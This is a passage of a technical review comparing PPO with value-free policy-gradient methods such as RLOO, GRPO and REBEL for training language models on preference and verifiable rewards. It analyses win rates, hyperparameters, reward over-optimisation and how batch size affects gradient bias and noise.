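| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 52.3 | 39.0 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| REINFORCE | 47.2 | 55.3 | 27.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| RAFT, 2 responses | 52.8 | 58.4 | 28.9 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | 58.6 | 62.2 | 29.2 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
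| RLOO, 4 responses | 60.6 | 64.1 | 27.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| RAFT, 4 responses | 62.4 | 63.3 | 30.1 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 61.9 | 33.8 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, or about a dozen words. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, and answers that short are seldom very helpful. The win rate rises with every increase in length up to about 60 tokens. Longer answers may have been better, or GPT-4 may favour length, and these explanations can't be separated without a length-controlled comparison.

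The reward model can't explain PPO's short answers, because all the other reinforcement learning methods trained on the same reward model and produced answers that were at least twice as long and received higher rewards. PPO failed to maximise its reward, which is a different problem from maximising it and still getting bad answers.

Perplexity here measures how well the trained model predicts the preferred responses in the test set. A value of 27.6 means that the model gives each token of those responses a probability of about 1 in 28 on average (a geometric mean). Perplexity is a proxy for fluency, though strictly it shows how far training has moved the model away from the kind of text people preferred. PPO and vanilla policy gradient moved it furthest.

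PPO's high diversity scores are mostly an effect of length. The scores divide the number of distinct tokens, or pairs of tokens, by the total number, and shorter texts repeat fewer of them. If the count runs over all 1,000 responses, as such low values suggest, PPO and RLOO with four responses had vocabularies of similar size, about 5,600 distinct tokens (0.34 × 16,500) for PPO and 6,100 (0.10 × 60,600) for RLOO. RLOO also used more distinct pairs, about 26,000 compared with PPO's 10,000.

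PPO's rewards varied the least, with a variance of 2.3 compared with 3.1 for RLOO with four responses. Low variance is desirable where a single bad response could do serious harm, as Ahmadian and colleagues note, but it is not much of an advantage when the average reward is low, as PPO's was.

### Whether the PPO runs were weak

Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of 1×10⁻⁶, 1×10⁻⁵ and 2×10⁻⁵ for RLOO, but only the lower two for PPO. This difference in tuning didn't affect the comparison, because they used the lowest rate throughout. An even lower rate might have helped, however, and the paper mentions no search over PPO's other settings.

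λ is probably the setting that matters most here. PPO differs from vanilla policy gradient in bootstrapping and clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues found that removing clipping made little difference, so bootstrapping is the likely cause of the 20-point gap on HH with Llama. In separate runs on that task, the reward during training fell each time they lowered λ, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. But the training details don't include the λ used for PPO's scores in the table, how the value model was initialised, or how many random seeds were used for each score.

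PPO's short answers resemble the shrinking responses that Yuan and colleagues found when training on mathematics with a verifiable reward, which they traced to a badly initialised value model. The same fault may have shortened the answers here, on a smaller scale. Vanilla policy gradient would have avoided this problem because it doesn't bootstrap from value estimates. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern of scores better than the idea that PPO is unsuited to preference training in general.

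The comparison is still fair. A capable team ran a fairly ordinary PPO and got poor results, as many PPO users can expect to. Their results are good evidence that PPO is easy to get wrong, but much weaker evidence about how well it performs when it works.

### A better PPO result on the same task

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proposes another method without a value model or clipping, and collects scores for several algorithms on TL;DR with Pythia-6.9B.

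| Method | Win rate against human-written summaries |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 45.2 |
| DPO | 68.4 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 |
| PPO | 77.6 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 |
| REBEL | 78.1 |

In this table PPO is level with the best version of RLOO, but the scores come from three teams. Gao and colleagues ran fine-tuning, DPO and REBEL themselves. They copied the REINFORCE and RLOO scores from Ahmadian and colleagues, and credit the PPO score to Huang and colleagues, whose PPO reproduction supplied the settings for the earlier walkthrough. Huang and colleagues plot their win rates and write that GPT-3.5 preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model "nearly 80% of the time". The PPO score of 77.6 is consistent with that, though it isn't clear whether it comes from their best run or an average of several.

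With the same dataset and model size, PPO scores 67.6 in one paper's run and 77.6 in another's. That difference is about as large as RLOO's lead over PPO on this task. The two runs differed in many ways.

| | Ahmadian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO win rate | 67.6 | 77.6 (as *REBEL* reports it) |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| What the judging prompt stresses | Precise and concise | Accuracy, coverage and coherence |
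| Responses sampled in training | At most 307,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gradient steps per batch of 512 | 2 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 1 millionth, constant after warm-up | 3 millionths, falling over the run |
| KL coefficient β | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| λ | Not stated | 0.95 |
| Seeds | Not stated | 4 |

Some of the ten points may come from bias in the judge, GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues found that PPO's win rate rose with the length of its summaries, and suggest that the judge may favor longer ones. A judging prompt that emphasizes coverage would reward length more than one that emphasizes concision.

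The amount of training also differed. The Adam optimiser's step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so the sum of the learning rate over all gradient steps roughly measures how far a run can move the model. For Huang and colleagues, the sum is about 0.012, from roughly 7,800 steps at an average learning rate of 1.5 millionths. For Ahmadian and colleagues, it is at most 0.0012. By this measure, the PPO run that scored 77.6 could move the model about ten times as far as Ahmadian and colleagues' run.

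Gao and colleagues ran PPO themselves, which helps separate the effect of the judge from that of the training. They trained smaller Pythia models with three seeds each and had GPT-4 compare 600 summaries with human-written ones.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.7 | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| | Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| | PPO | 51.7 | 1.74 | 29.3 |
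| | REBEL | 55.1 | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 53.7 | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| | Iterative DPO | 63.1 | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| | PPO | 67.4 | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| | REBEL | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 |

Their PPO model scored 67.4 with 2.8 billion parameters, almost the same as the 67.6 that Ahmadian and colleagues got with 6.9 billion. Both teams used GPT-4 as the judge, and their DPO scores at 6.9 billion parameters (68.4 and 66.6) suggest that the judging was about equally strict. PPO also gained almost 16 points when the model grew from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, so a 6.9-billion-parameter model should score well above 67. This is the clearest sign that the PPO run in the original comparison was weak.

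If each step used 512 prompts with four responses each, RLOO sampled up to 1.2 million responses over its 600 steps, similar to the million that Huang and colleagues used to train PPO. RLOO scored 77.9 and PPO scored 77.6. These scores came from different judges, so they can't be compared precisely, but there is no good evidence that either method is better at summarisation when both train for long enough.

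### What REBEL adds

REBEL is close enough to RLOO that its own results against PPO bear on the question. For each prompt the policy writes two responses, y and y′. REBEL then adjusts the policy to reduce

( (1/η) [ log( π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) ) − log( π(y′|x)/π_old(y′|x) ) ] − [ r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ] )²

where η sets the size of the change. In words, the policy should shift its probabilities towards the better response by an amount that matches the difference in reward. Just after the policy has generated a batch, both log ratios are zero, and the gradient step points in the direction

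( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) ) × ( ∇log π(y|x) − ∇log π(y′|x) )

This is the two-response RLOO gradient apart from a constant. On later steps with the same batch, the gradient shrinks as the shift approaches its target, so REBEL's loss itself limits how far reusing a batch can move the policy, while PPO uses clipping for this purpose.

In the table above, REBEL beat PPO by 3.4 points at 1.4 billion parameters and 2.8 points at 2.8 billion. The standard deviation across seeds was about 1.3 to 1.4 points for each method, so the lead is probably real, though small. REBEL also moved somewhat further from the reference model than PPO did. Gao and colleagues were presenting REBEL, so they had more reason to tune it than PPO, but their PPO baseline clearly worked.

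With the 2.8-billion-parameter model and a batch of 512 prompts, PPO and RLOO with four responses per prompt both took longer and used more memory than REBEL. REINFORCE with one response took less time and memory than all three but had a lower win rate, while RLOO with four responses matched PPO's quality.

### A comparison at 70 billion parameters

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favor of REINFORCE. The experiments started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is ten times larger than the models above and which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Their main purpose was to test a new preference dataset and reward model. The reward model led RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, in October 2024 with 94.1% accuracy.

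The paper compares policies trained with DPO, PPO and a method it calls REINFORCE, which is RLOO with four responses per prompt and the KL penalty in the reward. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model. All three benchmarks in the table use a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
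| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Best DPO variant | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE (RLOO) | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE raised the Arena-Hard score by 29 points and PPO raised it by 3, which is within the margin of error. The REINFORCE model writes longer answers, and these Arena-Hard scores aren't corrected for length. On AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, REINFORCE leads PPO by 14 points with a standard error of about 2.4.

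Poor tuning is a less plausible explanation this time. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of settings for PPO (five learning rates, five KL coefficients and three batch sizes) and eight for REINFORCE, because they found PPO more sensitive to its settings. They initialized the value model as a copy of the reward model and gave it 30 warm-up steps. They also ran PPO twice in a row, starting the second round from the best checkpoint of the first.

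Their explanation is that the learned value model adds bias and instability, while the leave-one-out baseline is unbiased and stable. The reward curves support part of this, since REINFORCE achieved much higher rewards than PPO during training. PPO failed to maximise the reward, as it had in the original comparison.

A more specific reason may be the rewards themselves. Wang and colleagues say that their reward model's scores have no fixed scale and are meaningful only when compared with scores for other responses to the same prompt. On RewardBench, the scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. This makes a baseline suited to each prompt very valuable, and PPO's value model has to learn one.

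PPO's value model also had little time to learn. The selected PPO policy came after 26 updates with 128 responses each and 40 more with 256 each, about 13,600 responses in all. Huang and colleagues trained their value model on a million responses for a narrower task. The REINFORCE run was also short, at 95 updates and about 24,000 responses if its batch of 64 counts prompts, but RLOO's baseline works from the first batch. The experiment shows a clear advantage for REINFORCE in short runs on varied prompts, which are a common final stage of training a chat model. It can't show how PPO would perform after a long run or with a properly pretrained value model.

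Wang and colleagues report that REINFORCE used more compute than PPO (64 node-hours versus 50, where a node is a machine with eight GPUs).

### Later comparisons

Nvidia's follow-up project, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used RLOO because of this result and includes no PPO run, so it isn't a second test of the comparison. Direct comparisons have stayed rare partly because a group that has settled on a method has little reason to spend GPU time on the alternative.

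Most comparisons of PPO with REINFORCE-style methods from 2025 and 2026 use verifiable rewards. Among those with preference rewards, the most detailed scores come from the experiments on DVPO, the method with a frozen value model. Ordinary PPO scored higher than GRPO in five of the eight comparisons and lower in three, though the largest difference was in GRPO's favour. None of the differences was close to the 26-point gap that Wang and colleagues found on Arena-Hard. But the batch size was only 8, so the near tie may overstate how well PPO compares with GRPO. For its chat experiment, *REINFORCE++* reports scores for several methods without a value model but none for PPO.

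ReMax had a small lead over PPO in the older ReMax experiment, which is consistent with the results in *REBEL*. When PPO works, methods without a value model match it or do slightly better. The very large gaps occurred in experiments where PPO barely improved on its starting model or produced answers of a dozen words.

These comparisons also use old models. The largest policy is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, from 2024, and the original comparison used base models from 2023. Stronger policies and reward models could change the result in either direction, and the published preference-reward comparisons don't show which.

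### Over-optimising the reward model

Ahmadian and colleagues say they did not study over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. They also didn't check GPT-4's judgements against people's. Both omissions matter for a claim that one algorithm maximises rewards better than another.

In theory, all the methods here that put the KL penalty in the reward are heading for the same policy. The policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty is

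π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x,y)/β )

Ahmadian and colleagues used β = 0.03 for summaries. At that value, if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, the optimal policy raises the ratio of their probabilities to 28 times what it is under the reference model. A policy that reached this optimum would exploit every small error in the reward model. Training stops long before that, so how much a policy over-optimises depends on how fast the method moves it and when the researchers stop. A faster optimiser will over-optimise sooner at the same β, but that doesn't make it a worse algorithm. A fair comparison is therefore between policies that have moved equally far from the reference model.

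The *REBEL* results allow a rough version of this. At 2.8 billion parameters, PPO and iterative DPO had the same reward model score (2.37) and nearly the same KL divergence, but PPO's win rate was 4 points higher. Ordinary DPO had a slightly higher reward score than PPO, but more than twice the KL divergence and a win rate 14 points lower. A reward score alone is a poor guide to quality when the methods differ. Between PPO and REBEL, the method with the higher reward score also had the higher win rate at both model sizes, so neither shows signs of over-optimisation at that stage of training.

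In the original comparison, the order of the win rates mostly followed the order of the rewards, which is evidence against severe over-optimisation. The exception was RLOO on HH with Pythia, where two responses per prompt gave a better win rate than four. Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RLOO with a noisy reward by adding random numbers to the scores. RLOO's true reward fell, but when the noise was large it fell much less than RAFT's. They didn't run this test on PPO. Random noise is also a milder problem than a consistent flaw, because it averages out over many samples, whereas a reward model that always overrates a certain phrase will keep pushing the policy towards it.

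Over-optimisation occurs with both kinds of method. In the two 1-billion-parameter PPO runs that went wrong for Huang and colleagues, the KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. ReMax lost almost all of its gain on a strong chat model when Li and colleagues doubled the number of prompts. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with REBEL in three rounds, each covering the whole dataset. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 22.3 to 34.5 in the first round, then fell to 30.4 and 30.0, which Gao and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting to the training data. Its AlpacaEval 2 score stayed near 50 throughout, so two automatic evaluations can give conflicting evidence about whether a policy is getting worse.

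The accuracy of the reward model may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Both PPO runs that over-optimised used the inaccurate 1-billion-parameter reward model. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on 73% and 77% of comparisons. The same PPO code and settings produced summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred more often as the models grew.

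## When larger batches can replace a value model

Ahmadian and colleagues argue against bootstrapping because a fine-tuned language model's policy gradients have little noise to begin with, so a value model's predictions add bias while barely reducing the noise. But the noise also depends on how many responses the gradient averages over, so their claim could be true for a batch of 2,048 responses but not for a batch of 16. A comparison of PPO with GRPO could also give different results at those two batch sizes.

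### What the λ test measured

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the claim in Llama runs on HH with λ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The preference reward fell each time they lowered λ.

The observed reward's share of the estimated return falls quickly as λ drops below 1. In a 40-token answer, the reward makes up all of the first token's estimated return at λ = 1, about 14% at λ = 0.95, and less than a billionth at λ = 0.5. Three of the four settings therefore rely mostly on the value model for the early tokens.

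Lowering λ reduces noise but brings in the value model's errors, and the reward curves show only the net effect. With a poor enough value model, a low λ would do worse than a high one however noisy the gradient was. The test is therefore good evidence that bootstrapping from this value model did more harm than good, but it doesn't measure the amount of noise.

The batch size also favoured λ = 1. The Llama runs used batches of 2,048 responses, and averaging over that many had already removed most of the noise that bootstrapping could have reduced. With 32 responses per batch, the variance of the gradient estimate would have been 64 times as large, with the same bias. These runs don't show whether λ = 1 would still have performed best at that batch size.

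### Why predictable tokens can still give noisy gradients

Ahmadian and colleagues also offer indirect evidence. Their fine-tuned Llama model put most of its probability on a few tokens at each position. Entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, dropped most sharply after the first token and stayed low, rising slightly towards the end of the response. The researchers conclude that the variance in the probability of the generated responses should be low.

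One problem with this, which came up earlier, is that responses made of predictable tokens can still differ a lot in reward. Another is that concentration shrinks the gradient's random part less than one might expect. At each position the policy computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities p_j. When it samples token k, the gradient of log p_k with respect to the scores is 1 − p_k for token k and −p_j for each other token. The squared length of this gradient, averaged over the tokens the policy might sample, is

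1 − Σ_j p_j²

With 32,000 equally likely tokens, 1 − Σ p_j² is almost exactly 1. If the top token's probability averages 0.6 across positions, roughly as in their model, the average of 1 − Σ p_j² is between 0.40 and 0.64. The lower limit holds because Σ p_j² never exceeds the largest probability, and the upper limit holds because Σ p_j² averages at least 0.6². Going from uniformly random tokens to a fluent language model therefore reduces this source of noise by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. A 60-token response adds up 60 such terms.

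The size of the noise matters only relative to the true gradient, which may also be small for a fluent policy because it has less left to learn. Token probabilities don't measure this ratio.

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about how much of the gradient is noise. The length of a batch's gradient should fall with the square root of the batch size if the gradient is mostly noise, and should hardly change if it is mostly the true gradient. In GRPO runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per update, the length scaled as the batch size to the power −0.468, close to the −0.5 expected from pure noise. Only the largest batches departed from this pattern, so noise still made up most of the gradient at batch sizes that many researchers would consider big.

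I'd be wary of applying that number to short chat responses, but it is evidence against the general idea that starting from a strong language model keeps gradient noise low. It doesn't settle whether to use a larger batch or a value model to reduce the noise, since both can.

### PPO and GRPO at two settings of λ

The supplement to the journal article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a small test of λ with a verifiable reward. DeepSeek's researchers used the MATH problems to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for any one token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95, which they call the default in most open-source code, but came close to GRPO with λ = 1.

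This agrees with the preference-reward result from Ahmadian and colleagues but seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose policy did much better with λ = 0.95 than with λ = 1. The most likely reason is a difference in the value models. Yuan and colleagues pretrained theirs and then trained it on the observed return, whatever λ the policy used. DeepSeek's account of the comparison mentions neither step. If DeepSeek used one λ for both networks, as in ordinary PPO, raising it to 1 also gave the value model a better target, which may explain part of the improvement.

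The DeepSeek team doubts that better training would solve the problem for long answers. A reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so it is hard to predict the final answer from a partial one. This is a reason to expect the value model to make large errors early in a response, where a bootstrapped advantage depends on it most. The team concludes that well-tuned PPO can perform comparably to GRPO but is less practical because it needs the tuning and an additional model.

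One report of λ = 1 going badly comes from *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In a PPO run on four olympiad problems, the computed returns began to grow exponentially at around step 100, while runs with λ below 1 on eight other problems were stable. The reward in the failed run stayed at −0.5, so the policy had no successes to learn from. Because the two sets of runs used different problems, it's hard to attribute the failure to λ.

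### A bias that a larger batch can't remove

Wei and colleagues tried to work out when each method should work better. They look at the gradient's direction and ignore its length, because optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient before each step. They measure the cosine of the angle between a batch's gradient and the true gradient. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular, so to a first approximation the step makes no progress.

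Two numbers describe each method:

- The alignment c is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true gradient. It is 1 if the method has no bias in direction.
- The noise scale ν is the variance of the estimate from a single trajectory (one response, or one complete agent run), divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

Call the average gradient μ and the noise in a batch of B trajectories ε. The noise averages zero, and its variance falls in proportion to B, so the batch gradient's average squared length is

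E|μ + ε|² = |μ|² + ν|μ|²/B = |μ|² (1 + ν/B)

Noise makes the batch gradient longer without, on average, moving it any further in the right direction. The part that lies along the true gradient still averages c|μ|. Dividing that by the typical length gives

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

This is an approximation, because the average of a ratio isn't quite the ratio of the averages. It works well when the gradient's length varies little from batch to batch.

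When B equals ν, the expected cosine is 71% of c. When B is much smaller than ν, the cosine grows with the square root of B. When B is much larger, it levels off at c, so a larger batch cannot correct for a method's bias.

Suppose that PPO has the lower noise scale and GRPO the better alignment. The two are equally good when

c_PPO² / (1 + ν_PPO/B) = c_GRPO² / (1 + ν_GRPO/B)

Multiplying out gives c_PPO² (B + ν_GRPO) = c_GRPO² (B + ν_PPO), and therefore

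B* = ( c_PPO² ν_GRPO − c_GRPO² ν_PPO ) / ( c_GRPO² − c_PPO² )

GRPO's gradients are closer in direction to the true gradient than PPO's when the batch is larger than B*, and PPO's are closer when it is smaller. If B* is negative, GRPO's are closer at every batch size.

With invented values of c = 0.8 and ν = 400 for PPO, and c = 1 and ν = 4,000 for GRPO, B* = (0.64 × 4,000 − 400) / (1 − 0.64) = 2,160 / 0.36 = 6,000.

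| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 512 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 2,048 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 50,000 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

With a batch of 16 responses, PPO's update direction is two and a half times as good as GRPO's, though both are poor. At 50,000 responses, larger batches no longer improve PPO's direction.

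Less bootstrapping shifts the crossing point considerably. If a higher λ raised PPO's alignment to 0.95 and its noise scale to 1,000, B* would be about 27,000. Both methods would have cosines above 0.9 at that batch size, so a real experiment would probably show no clear difference between them.

With λ = 1, PPO has no bootstrapping bias, so both alignments are about 1 and the curves never cross. The baseline that leaves less noise gives better results at every batch size, by a margin that shrinks as batches grow. The usual account, in which GRPO overtakes PPO once the batch is large enough, depends on bootstrapping and doesn't apply when the value model serves only as a baseline.

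### Why long responses need larger batches

Wei and colleagues also show why the crossing point might depend on length. The simplest estimator has no baseline and multiplies a trajectory's final reward by the sum of its H token gradients ∇log π(y_t|s_t). Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and each token gradient has an average squared norm of at most C.

Squaring the sum produces H squared terms and many products of two different tokens' gradients. The products average zero, because a later token's gradient averages zero whatever came before it, by the same argument that makes baselines harmless. So the squared sum averages at most CH, and

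variance of one trajectory's gradient ≤ CH

The limit on the variance grows in proportion to response length, because the total reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the response is. A robot that collects reward at every step has a much looser limit, proportional to H³, where H is the number of steps. If the true gradient doesn't shrink as responses get longer, the limit on the noise scale also grows in proportion to response length.

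This limit allows noise to grow with length but doesn't prove that it will, and it doesn't account for GRPO's baseline or PPO's bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues therefore measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up a pole) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), with a single reward at the end of each attempt. When attempts grew from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum. The growth was uneven, and in Pendulum nearly all of it came between 5 and 25 actions.

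These tasks were also small enough to test the cosine formula. The HalfCheetah policy has only 5,772 parameters, so about two million attempts gave a nearly exact estimate of the true gradient. With c and ν estimated from batches of 65,536, the formula predicted the cosines at smaller batch sizes with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum.

The value models were less reliable than the formula. In HalfCheetah, PPO's average gradient was always less well aligned than GRPO's, as expected, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons. With heavy bootstrapping, PPO's gradient also became less well aligned as training went on.

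### Training at different batch sizes

The main experiments of Wei and colleagues include more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. All the runs used verifiable rewards or simulated control scores. PPO and GRPO used the same policy objective but computed advantages differently. Instead of using PPO's clipping, the shared objective drops any token whose probability has fallen below half or risen above five times its value when it was generated.

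PPO used the length-adaptive λ from *VAPO*, with α set to 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. Each token's advantage then includes at least about 0.005%, 14% or 51% of the observed reward, respectively, so PPO bootstraps heavily at α = 0.1 and lightly at α = 1.5. Neither language task included a run with λ = 1.

In mathematics, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. For the agent task, they gave Qwen3.5-4B a computer terminal and up to 64 turns to complete each job, which a hidden test then graded. The table shows average test scores over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

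| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agent | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
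| | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 at 16. At batch sizes of 1,024 and above, GRPO led heavily bootstrapped PPO (α = 0.1) and tied with the other two PPO settings. PPO with α = 0.1 seemed to reach a ceiling. It gained less than a point between batch sizes of 256 and 4,096, while GRPO gained 1.6 and α = 1.5 gained 0.9, and it finished more than a point below all the others.

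Some of PPO's lead at the smallest batches comes mainly from how GRPO groups responses, rather than from PPO's value model. GRPO needs multiple responses to each problem, so its batch of 4 held two responses to each of two problems. Two responses to the same problem get the same 0-or-1 reward at least half the time, and that group then provides no training signal. Batches of 4 or 16 are also rarely used in practice.

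The terminal results matter more because 128 and 512 are realistic sizes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model, on 512 responses per update, according to the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *VAPO* also used 512. In the terminal task, PPO led all four comparisons at these sizes by 2.9 to 5.9 points, while at 2,048 the three methods were within 0.6 points. However, each score comes from a single training run. The standard errors, all below one point, come from testing the same trained model repeatedly, so they don't include variation between training runs.

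The control-task experiments added detail to the pattern, with five runs per setting. In these experiments, GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, and a method counts as ahead if its lead is more than twice the standard error.

| Task | Actions per attempt | Against PPO, α = 0.1 | Against PPO, α = 0.5 | Against PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
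| | 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| | 200 | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| | 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tied from 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
| | 200 | Tied from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |

GRPO mostly needed larger batches to match PPO when attempts were longer, when the task was more complex and when PPO bootstrapped less. The exception was the longest version of HalfCheetah, where heavily bootstrapped PPO had lost its lead by a batch size of 256.

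Wei and colleagues also ran PPO with λ = 1 on the control tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored within 0.004 of the α = 1.5 version at every batch size. At these settings, the value model was useful as a baseline, but the small amount of bootstrapping left at α = 1.5 added nothing. Ahmadian and colleagues' original argument was against bootstrapping, and a noisy gradient can justify a learned baseline without justifying a low λ. In mathematics, moderate bootstrapping may have helped with the smallest batches. At a batch size of 4, α = 0.5 scored 1.5 points higher than α = 1.5, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.8.

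*VAPO* is hard to reconcile with these results. It used α = 0.05, which means heavier bootstrapping than in any of these runs, and still beat a method without a value model at a batch size of 512. Its answers were much longer, which should favour PPO, and its lead came partly from a loss that the other method didn't use.

### What the smaller batches save

A value model takes time to train, so Wei and colleagues also compared scores at equal compute. In the terminal task, PPO with α = 0.5 scored 33.8 with batches of 128 and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. With batches of 2,048, the scores were level and GRPO used 18–29% fewer GPU-hours than the two PPO versions.

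The estimates exclude pretraining the value model, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal task. All the PPO runs shared one pretrained value model. Training a single agent with PPO would take about 141 GPU-hours including pretraining, still less than half of GRPO's 342. In mathematics, pretraining took only half a GPU-hour.

The value model saves compute because agent training spends most of its compute generating text. In the terminal task, generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time, not counting the separate machines that ran the agent's commands. A value model that lets the policy learn as much from a quarter of the trajectories therefore saves more compute than its own training uses. The advantage is smaller when responses are short and quick to generate, and the estimates don't account for the extra memory the value model needs.

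In mathematics, heavily bootstrapped PPO was among the most efficient choices for small compute budgets. For large budgets, GRPO with batches of 1,024 was a strong choice because it had the highest average score of any run and used less compute than every run with batches of 4,096.

### How far to trust the crossing points

I'd worry most about the learning rate. Wei and colleagues used the same policy learning rate, one millionth, at every batch size in both language tasks. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* calls this practice "common but inappropriate". In its GRPO runs, raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size made batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts about equally efficient per response. By that rule, a batch of 4,096 needs a learning rate 32 times as high as a batch of 4.

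A fixed learning rate is fair in the sense that both methods use the same rate at each batch size, but noisy gradients usually need a lower rate than steady ones. At small batches, GRPO might have gained more from a lower rate than PPO would have. At large batches, both methods may have fallen short of what they could achieve in the fixed number of steps. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any particular batch size at which the two methods' results cross.

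The value models also received information hidden from the policy: a reference solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal task. In mathematics, the value model with the solution explained 97% of the variance in rewards by the last token, compared with 53% for one without it, but the average test scores of the policies trained with them differed by at most 0.3 points. Nobody ran the same check in the terminal task, where PPO's lead was largest.

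The explanation in terms of alignment and noise is also less well supported for language models than for the control tasks. Wei and colleagues estimated some gradient directions in mathematics, but only to choose the number of responses per prompt. They didn't test whether measured values of c and ν predicted the crossover there. Both policies were small, at 3 and 4 billion parameters, and a larger one could have a different noise scale.

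### Short responses and preference rewards

None of these experiments used a preference reward, so applying their results to the original dispute takes some inference. Ahmadian and colleagues' runs differ from the mathematics and terminal runs mainly in response length. Their Llama models' responses averaged between 16 and 104 tokens, depending on the method. The Pythia runs collected 512 responses at a time and used 256 for each gradient step, and the Llama runs used 2,048.

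If the noise scale grows with length, it should be much lower for answers this short, and the crossing point should come at a much smaller batch size. For example, suppose the invented noise scales of 400 and 4,000 were for 1,000-token answers, and the noise scale is exactly proportional to length. For 60-token answers, the noise scales would be 24 and 240, and B* would fall from 6,000 to 360.

| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
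|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 2,048 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

On these made-up numbers, bootstrapping would help about as much as it hurt in the Pythia runs and would clearly hurt in the Llama runs. The real results follow a similar pattern, with vanilla policy gradient beating PPO in all three settings but by far the most with Llama. The larger batch could explain this if it removed the noise and left the bias. But the Llama runs also used a different base model, and a worse value model would explain the gap just as well, so I wouldn't put much weight on the match.

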